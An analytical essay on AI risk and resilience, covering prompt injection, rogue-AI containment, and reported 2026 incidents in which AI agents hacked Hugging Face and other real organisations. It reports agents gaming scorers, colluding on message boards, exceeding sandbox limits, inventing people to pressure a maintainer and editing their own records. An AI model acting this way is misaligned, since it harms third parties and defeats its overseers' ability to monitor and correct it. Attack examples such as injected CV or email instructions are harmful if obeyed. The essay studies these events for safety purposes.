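Renting a processor that can run the small Qwen model costs $1 to $2 an hour. Running 100,000 copies at $1.50 an hour each would cost about $1.3 billion a year, roughly what North Korea stole from Bybit. They would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Yet a single computing centre that the AI company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 had as many processors, and more powerful ones.

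Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, suggests that defenders may have an advantage in computing power. A rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices while overcoming their defences, but an AI built to hunt it could use whole data centres. If ability depends on computing power, that difference could determine which AI wins.

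This argument would be weaker if small models became capable enough. Qwen's small version copied itself more reliably than the larger one, which succeeded in only 19 per cent of runs. Air and colleagues say that models the size of the small one can run on consumer hardware. In Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), Anthropic describes experiments with several models on cheap Android TV boxes. Anthropic concluded that small models might soon find such devices and spread across them, although it did not show this happening outside the laboratory. There are far more TV boxes than AI servers, and hardly anyone monitors them. But a model that fits on a TV box is much weaker than the best ones, so it might be able to spread but not do the most dangerous things.

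An AI might also avoid needing its own hardware by using stolen accounts to run on an AI company's service. The company could close those accounts once it noticed them.

The argument fails most completely if the rogue AI is already running in its developer's data centre. There it can use scarce processors that someone else pays for, and heavy use looks normal. Defenders would also lose part of their advantage in computing power, because the attacker would be using some of that power. People then depend on the developer's monitoring for protection, so METR's finding needs to be retested with each new generation of models.

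### Removing a rogue AI

Gruetzemacher proposes dealing with a rogue AI in two stages. People first contain it by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. They then eliminate it before restoring these, because otherwise it could return as soon as the power came back on. He warns that the AI might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices.

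Finding every copy would be extremely hard. If there were 10,000 copies and defenders had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, they would miss about ten on average, and their chance of finding every copy would be about one in 22,000.

Defenders may not need to find every copy of an AI, however. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, and large numbers still carried it years later. It did little further harm because security companies and internet authorities had blocked the web addresses through which its makers could send it instructions. Defenders could live with a few surviving copies of an AI in the same way if patches and monitoring kept them from spreading. A capable AI is riskier to leave in place than Conficker, since it needs no outside instructions and could wait for someone to discover a new flaw.

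If an AI had already spread around the world, the available weapons would be poor. Vermeer examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Buildings might shield the computers inside, while the power grid that people depend on could suffer badly. Other nuclear powers might also take the explosions for an attack.
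- An internet shutdown would have to overcome a network designed to route around damage, with more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would be easier, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But an AI could simply use the numbers.
- Defenders could release AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer finds these more promising but highly speculative. A tool with enough freedom to win might itself escape control.

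He concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a situation is therefore most important. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre, which could work well while the AI is still in only a few places. Detecting a rogue AI early therefore makes it easier to remove.

Geer's fallbacks would help here too. A government will hesitate to shut down networks if hospitals and food supplies would fail within days. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can cope with one, and that this might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover.

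### Harm that no backup can undo

A backup restores data, but it cannot make stolen information secret again. Equifax still had its records after the 2017 breach, but the hackers had copies. An AI could keep the passwords, money and copies of itself that it gained in one incident and use them in the next. Suppose each incident increased its computing power by 20 per cent and defenders then removed 10 per cent of the total. After 30 incidents, it would have about ten times its original computing power, even if every victim had recovered completely. Human criminals also keep their gains, but they retire, fall out with one another or go to prison.

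Physical harm can be even harder to reverse. Nobody can bring back a patient who died during a hospital outage, and a released pathogen keeps copying itself after the computers are working again. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared two decades earlier began spreading again, most likely because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It was fairly mild, but its descendants circulated until 2009.

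AI is already making some of the relevant laboratory work easier. AISI found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that the best models were much better than human experts at answering questions about failed experiments. This is far from showing that an AI could cause a pandemic, because it would still need materials, equipment and someone to do the physical work. Vaccines and treatment can limit an outbreak, and societies have recovered from terrible epidemics, but they have no equivalent of restoring a computer by reinstalling clean software.

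## AI failures already handled as security incidents

People have already handled many AI failures, mostly in the same way they handle hacks. Someone finds the problem, fixes it, tells the victims and publishes a report. Two kinds of failure are now handled this way: outsiders trick AI systems into working against their own users, and AI systems being tested have broken into organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

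### Why a model can mistake text for a command

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI system reads during its work gets it to follow someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may obey. (David C is a technical director at the NCSC, which published the post in December 2025.)

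Databases once had a similar problem. Many websites build database commands from what visitors type, and in careless designs the database would run part of a visitor's text as a command. Attacks that exploit this, called SQL injection, peaked around 2010. Programmers then largely got rid of them by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can store or search for the text but never run it.

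A language model has no separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data, or train the model to give some parts priority. These measures make the model less likely to obey commands that appear in data, but don't rule it out.

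Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in what they read, because users sometimes want those instructions followed, such as when they ask an assistant to deal with the requests in an inbox or follow the installation guide on a web page. The model has to identify which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to make it choose wrongly.

David C therefore thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated SQL injection. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people. The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was promoting Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent clicks and types on the user's behalf. Unlike Cohen's proof about virus detectors,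 both statements concern the way current models work, and a different design might restore the separation between instructions and data.

### How often the attack works

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

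Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. In test results that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a single attempt succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. Attackers succeeded about a third of the time with ten attempts and about 63 per cent of the time with 100. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted attacks in some situations and was easy to fool in others. These results are a year old, and newer models are probably harder to fool.

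Even a very low success rate can matter, because an attacker can send the same email to a million people for almost nothing. If it fooled one assistant in 10,000, it would still have a hundred victims.

OpenAI tries to find these attacks before outsiders do. It trained a model to attack its browser agent and let that model test each attempt in a simulator that showed how the agent would respond and why. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks the model has found, and repeats the process. Software companies have used the same cycle of finding and fixing flaws for decades. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders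 can't tell how much each round helps.

### Restricting what an agent may do

Since developers can't stop every prompt injection, David C advises them to assume that some will succeed and to limit the damage. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to all the tools the model can use. An assistant that can only summarise emails might give a misleading summary, but if it can also make payments, it might send money to a thief.

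David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outside party, it should keep only the privileges that party would have. A company would not let a stranger into its payroll system, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have payroll access either. Ordinary software should enforce the limit, because instructions in an email can't override it.

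Such limits can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich designed a system in which one model plans the work without seeing outside text, and another reads the outside text but cannot take action. In a standard set of office tasks, the system completed 77 per cent with a security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without protection. The drop is moderate, but a business that pays for an agent to save time may not want to accept it.

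OpenAI advises people to give Atlas's agent narrow instructions and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. The agent also asks for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. Confirmation works only if people read what they are confirming, and a user who has approved fifty harmless requests may not look closely at the next one.

The harm from prompt injection has so far stayed within the limits that people accept for other kinds of computer crime. In 2025, for example, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could have made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that nobody had used it against customers. But the harm is limited by how little AI agents can access, and companies are giving them more access so that they can do more work. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one that followed the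 spread of databases on websites. He also says that a language model may be unsuitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### AI systems that attacked during tests

The misleading instruction can also come from another AI agent. While OpenAI's models were breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent stopped before a further step and reasoned that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had set up. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, as OpenAI reported in August.

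In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during several tests of their hacking ability. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, often by hiding a piece of information in a simulated network and telling the model to get it. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that the public version will have, so they can measure everything the model can do.

| Models | What they reached | Time before discovery | Who found out |
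|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, July | Dozens of Hugging Face's servers, accounts on four other services, and OpenAI's own research systems | At most 5 days at Hugging Face, 9 days at OpenAI | Each company's own monitoring |
| Claude, from April | Systems of three organisations | Up to three months | Anthropic, by reviewing old test records |
| Gemini, May | Systems of three companies | About two months | Apparently Irregular, the company running the test |
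| Claude and an OpenAI model at AISI, July | Real people and an open-source project, mostly without success | About 3 days | AISI's security team |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went furthest, taking complete control of one server and obtaining some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first disclosure that they also used login details other people had left exposed to get into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. Such tampering could have harmed many other organisations.

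Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators had first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to a model they could download and run themselves, and now advise other companies to have one ready before an attack.

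OpenAI took longer to find out what its own models were doing. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its network, where the agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

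Anthropic began reviewing its own test records after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems at three organisations across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 got 15 real systems to run its code within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to go further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

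Anthropic told its testing partner and the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing.

Google's model Gemini broke into three companies in May and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026), Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

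The cases at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) involved less access but more deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour.

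Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about one in 23,500, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about one in 12. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, and in most of them the model presumably never had a reason or an opportunity to leave the exercise. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and a very hard task. So neither figure is much use for predicting how often an agent would misbehave in an ordinary job, and both include only the cases that reviewers recognised.

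### What kept the harm small

The harm seems to have been modest in all of these cases. The attackers got some private data and credentials, and many people had to spend time cleaning up. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to do well in a test. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from the week of the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and within four hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they had read that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

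The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer. They could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. They had no use for Hugging Face's customers and no reason to damage its servers.

OpenAI reports that, despite this aim, some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". Omohundro had predicted that systems with very different goals would all seek resources in this way. Here the agents collected resources only for the test, and had been doing so for less than two weeks when OpenAI shut the runs down.

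Gemini also stopped on its own, as did Anthropic's research model once it recognized that its target was real. Several of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But refusals protect a victim much less when there are many agents. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had been 99% likely to refuse, about 12 would still have gone ahead, and one was enough to let hundreds of others follow.

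Ordinary security practice stopped some of the attempts. In the AISI incidents, the malicious code failed because a careful maintainer read it and because a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on human vigilance. In Anthropic's cases, the two victims who had noticed nothing played no part in limiting the harm. It was limited because the test runs ended and Claude had no instructions to return.

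### Misaligned models or badly run tests

OpenAI and Anthropic explained their incidents differently. OpenAI called its own a "warning shot" and blamed it partly on misaligned behaviour. Its agents cheated to get a higher score, would not give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task.)

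Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the two cases. OpenAI's agents had no internet access and found a way to get it. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. When Claude came across a real company, it often had reason to think the company was part of the exercise.

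OpenAI's records also contain good evidence that training had encouraged the misbehaviour. Probing of forbidden systems and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In another exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead, and training rewarded it with a high score. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who finds cheating on tests unrelated to hacking more worrying than cheating on hacking tests. In a hacking test, the model is instructed to break into things, so it is less surprising when it breaks into the wrong one.

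Anthropic's explanation accounts for how Claude reached real systems, but not for everything it did there. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. The explanation might excuse the initial intrusion, but not the decision to continue after that point. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

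AISI's cases make a purely operational explanation harder to defend. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. AISI had intended it to have internet access, and this time nobody had mistakenly told it that it had none. Faulty instructions made some tasks seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved even in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

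In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed "that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added a test in which a faulty setup leaves the model no permitted way to succeed.

OpenAI's account also includes plenty of operational failure. The company had not applied its usual safeguards or its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. When it later gave the model the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that estimate is generous because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

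The two readings matter because they suggest different repairs. Developers can contain the tests better if the tests were at fault, but if the models were at fault, they will still cause trouble wherever the containment has a gap. Both companies have worked on both problems. OpenAI paused some of its training, put its largest planned run on hold and now trains models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Its staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It had resumed them by early September with new rules for outside testers, and it moved 150 product engineers to security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

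### How well people learned from the incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led others to find their own problems, as incident reports are meant to do. Anthropic began its review two days after the announcement and had found all three incidents by the next day. Irregular says it had fixed the known issues on its side by September, and AISI is checking its old tests for similar behaviour.

The reviews also found a common-cause failure. Irregular confirmed that the problems behind Gemini's break-ins had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. Competing companies had all relied on the same tester, so one set of mistakes exposed third parties to several of their models.

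Developers can also read the reasoning of the models involved, while investigators of a normal breach have to work out what the attacker wanted from the traces left behind. In this case, the transcripts corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. They showed that most agents already had their answers and were trying to fool the scorer. This evidence is useful only as long as models write down what they are really doing, and some of the agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

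OpenAI missed several chances to learn before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they used as their board. The security team treated this as an ordinary security problem. It closed a known hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board and found another way onto the internet.

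Patching and rebuilding the server, which often ends an ordinary security incident, failed here because the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to cheat, and because the people in charge of the repair did not know what the agents had been using the service for. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC drew a similar conclusion from AISI's case. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

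Outsiders know about only some of the incidents. In May 2026, before any of these cases became public, METR reported 44 incidents at four leading developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company kept this to itself for weeks.

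California sued OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accuses the company of withholding details and calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent report it had commissioned, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It added that every major AI lab has found the same problem.

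### Systems with larger aims

The incidents are good evidence of what AI agents can do. Hundreds of agents worked together for days, broke into a well-known technology company and took over part of their own developer's network. An agent with a more dangerous aim could use the same abilities.

These tests are much weaker evidence of how an agent that wanted lasting power would behave, because such an agent would have to worry about people, and the agents in these tests had little reason to hide from them. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most of their concealment was aimed at the automatic scorer. They discussed their plans on a board that their developer could read, and caused so much activity that they crashed the service it ran on.

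An AI system that was hiding larger aims might do nothing suspicious in a test, because developers would retrain it or shut it down if it did. Suppose someone believed in June 2026 that there was a 10 per cent chance that some existing model was hiding such aims. Other models would have cheated on their tests that summer whether or not this was true, so the incidents give that person little reason to raise or lower the estimate.

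One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Less capable or less careful systems may well keep producing warnings for years. But developers now train models not to do what these agents did, and they judge the result largely by whether they see the behavior again. They would see the same improvement whether a model had lost the tendency to cheat or had learned to tell when people were watching.

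## Whether one unrecoverable failure rules out tolerance

People recovered from every incident of 2026. OpenAI shut its agents down, Hugging Face rebuilt its servers, and both companies changed how they worked. Tolerating a risk this way requires that, after each failure, someone can still repair the damage and learn from it. The best-known argument against treating AI like computer security is that a sufficiently capable AI would need to succeed only once to permanently end people's ability to recover.

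### An argument from imperfect security

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made this argument in 2016 with a co-author listed, presumably as a joke, as "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft. They began with what they called the Fundamental Theorem of Security, that every security system eventually fails. People have forged signatures, picked locks, bribed police officers and hijacked planes, and they could find no safeguard in history that had held forever.

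They accepted that ordinary security works well enough despite this. Defenders aim to reduce the number of successful attacks, usually lose only part of what they were protecting when they fail, and can do better next time. A superintelligent system, in their view, allows no partial failure. People either control it or they don't, and if they don't, they never get to try again. Nor could people safely test it in full beforehand, because the test would be as dangerous as the real thing. AI safety would therefore have to stop every attack, which is impossible if the supposed theorem is true.

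Their recommendations are milder than this suggests. They thought a ban would fail, because cheaper hardware would eventually bring the technology within reach of small teams. They objected to tolerating general systems, but they put the failures of narrow AI, which does one kind of job, on the same level as ordinary security failures, and they believed that narrow AI could supply most of the benefits.

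The "theorem" has no proof, and no evidence could refute it, since Yampolskiy and Spellchecker tell anyone whose system has not yet failed to "just wait longer". A safeguard that would last ten thousand years is good enough for most purposes. A safeguard can also fail without leading to the loss it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's agents were general systems that got past several safeguards, but the company still shut them down.

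The argument therefore depends on the premise that a single failure can be unrecoverable. Even a small chance of such a failure matters, because people would have to take that chance again every year. If AI failures were always recoverable, imperfect safeguards would be no worse for AI than they are for banks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the same premise at the centre of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare making a superintelligence safe to three kinds of engineering. Engineers cannot reach a space probe once it has launched. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. In computer security, a program that works for every ordinary user can still fail, because attackers search for the strange input its programmers never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence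 would combine these difficulties. People can test an AI as often as they like while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough.

Yudkowsky had recommended computer security as a model long before the book. In the 2017 wiki article *AI safety mindset*, he and others advised AI researchers to think like security engineers, who ask how someone could make a system fail. But in a dialogue from the same year, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he noted that someone building a simple internet service can look up how others guard against attackers, while someone building a wholly new kind of system has to invent the methods. Security engineers learned most of their methods from decades of breaches. If the first serious AI failure is unrecoverable, developers will have only minor failures to learn from.

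### How a small yearly risk adds up

If each year carries an independent 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable loss, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A risk that sounds tolerable for one year makes the loss more likely than not over a long lifetime.

The outcome is very different if the risk shrinks. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on. The yearly chances then add up to only about 10 per cent however long people continue, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of never suffering the loss at all. In general, if the yearly chance starts at a small value *p* and falls by a share *r* each year, the chance of never suffering the loss is roughly

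e^(−*p*/*r*)

The speed of the fall makes a large difference.

| Yearly chance of final loss | Chance of avoiding it for 100 years | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a hundredth a year | 53% | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth a year | 90% | 90% |

Living with AI risk indefinitely, as organizations do with computer security risk, is therefore acceptable only if the yearly chance of an unrecoverable failure is close to zero or keeps falling quickly. The Gordon-Loeb model justifies leaving some ordinary risk in place, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes a finite loss that the firm survives.

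According to *The Problem*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent. That is about 0.5 per cent a year. If the risk stayed at that level for a century, humanity's chance of surviving would be 59 per cent.

A fall of a tenth a year is demanding but has a precedent. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that airline deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold in 50 years. That is about 9 per cent a year. Airlines achieved it largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. AI developers would have to make similar progress by studying only near misses, and a dangerous system might avoid causing any.

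Showing that a risk is low enough is also very hard. Thirty years without a catastrophic cyberattack are compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 10 per cent. By the same statistical standard, showing that the yearly risk was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a loss. A good record would take too long to show that the risk is low enough, so confidence has to come from understanding what prevents the loss.

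People already tolerate a risk of roughly this kind from nuclear weapons. The commentator Liron Shapira guesses that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age. If that is right, the chance of getting through the first 80 years of the nuclear age was about 45 per cent, so survival is little evidence that the gamble was wise. While tolerating the danger, governments also worked to reduce it. They set up hotlines and signed treaties, and the world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000.

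This calculation covers only the risk from AI. People might reasonably accept a small chance of unrecoverable loss from AI if AI reduced a larger chance of it from something else, such as pandemics. They would have to compare the added risk and the reduction over the same period, rather than one year of AI risk with a lifetime of benefits.

### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reasoning in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Published estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a liberal government can legitimately restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

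"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid was on course to hit was already fixed, and further measurements settled the question. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where more research would not remove most of the uncertainty.

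The distinction changes the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI carries no risk of final loss, and a 10 per cent chance that it carries a risk of one in ten every year. The chance of a loss in the first year is still 1 per cent, but the chance of getting through a century is 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year. After ten safe years, the chance that the danger is real has dropped from 10 per cent to under 4 per cent. But if the danger is real, there is a 65 per cent chance that the loss happens within those ten years, so waiting is a poor way to find out. The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call for more research, but not treating the risk as zero in the meantime.

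Their own reason for expecting the risk to be low is that organisations require a system to perform reliably in less important decisions before giving it power over important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would not be given that power. They regard deception, where a system behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI.

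Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, an idea they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguished four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, making companies pay for harm afterwards, and improving society's capacity to deal with harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Resilience, the fourth, means acting early so that shocks cause less harm and people can cope with the harm that remains.

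Much of their programme would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. This part includes protecting the press and labour markets, building expertise in government, requiring developers to be open about their systems, protecting whistleblowers, and helping defenders adopt AI. They admit that other measures, such as encouraging competition and freely downloadable models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend those measures because they expect attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands to fail. If many businesses then relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all.

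Resilience answers Yampolskiy and Spellchecker only if society can still respond after the worst failure. Recovery depends on things like clean backups and people who can do the work, and a hostile AI would have most reason to attack these. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that few failures could prevent recovery. They make an exception for a company so dominant that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and they see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming so powerful.

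The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on the claim that early tests filter out dangerous systems. OpenAI's agents attacked real companies after training that had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. But the company noticed, paused some of its training and changed its methods, which is roughly the process Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Whether stronger defenders could hold off a superintelligence

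Barak takes superintelligence more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he still thinks humanity could survive a misaligned one. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With those weapons it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an agent can do depends on how powerful it is relative to others. He concedes that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. But if many people had such systems, the outcome would depend on how much computing power attackers and defenders each had.

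Societies already keep order by spending more on policing and defence than criminals, terrorists and hostile states spend on attacks. Barak expects the same approach to work with AI, though the necessary ratio may change. He also thinks attacks become disproportionately harder as they get larger, so killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be harder still.

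Barak therefore rejects what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology would devastate civilisation by default. He argues that if aligned systems are stronger than unaligned ones, they will discover each dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare. He adds that governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they could impose drastic measures quickly.

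Barak debated this with other researchers in the comments on a copy of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that defenders would face many separate threats, and that failing to stop any one of them could be unrecoverable. If AI produced ten such technologies within a few years and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of handling each, their chance of handling all ten would be about 60 per cent. Defenders may also lack the means to stop some threats. The commenter noted that deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but that nobody could have done it in 1825.

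Much of the discussion concerned mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. One participant thought that about 50 experts with enough time and money could create them and kill most of humanity. Barak answered that 5,000 experts working on defence should have a good chance against 50 attackers. The participant doubted this, because medicines might keep people alive, but most large plants could die, and lockdowns would not save the harvest. Another commenter thought the weapon was too hard to build and expected people to find a defence.

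Nobody in the exchange could measure how much effort defenders would need relative to attackers. Barak said he was no expert in biology and argued only that the ratio was finite. A finite ratio could still be 1,000 to 1, and defenders might not have a thousand times the attackers' resources.

Another objection was that defenders might not have the stronger systems. One commenter expected a few projects to control most of the computing power, and thought misaligned systems would be easier to build than aligned ones. Barak disagreed, arguing that companies have a commercial reason to align AI because customers want it to do what they ask. Others pointed out that an AI only pretending to be aligned would be just as useful to customers until it turned on them. Barak's case depends heavily on whether developers can distinguish an aligned AI from one that is pretending.

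Barak's comparison also has to cover more than rogue AI. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. An obedient system working for a terrorist would count among the attackers, so aligning every AI to its user would not by itself keep the defenders ahead.

### Buterin's case for defence

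Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the most detailed argument that people could defend themselves. He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's barely change, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

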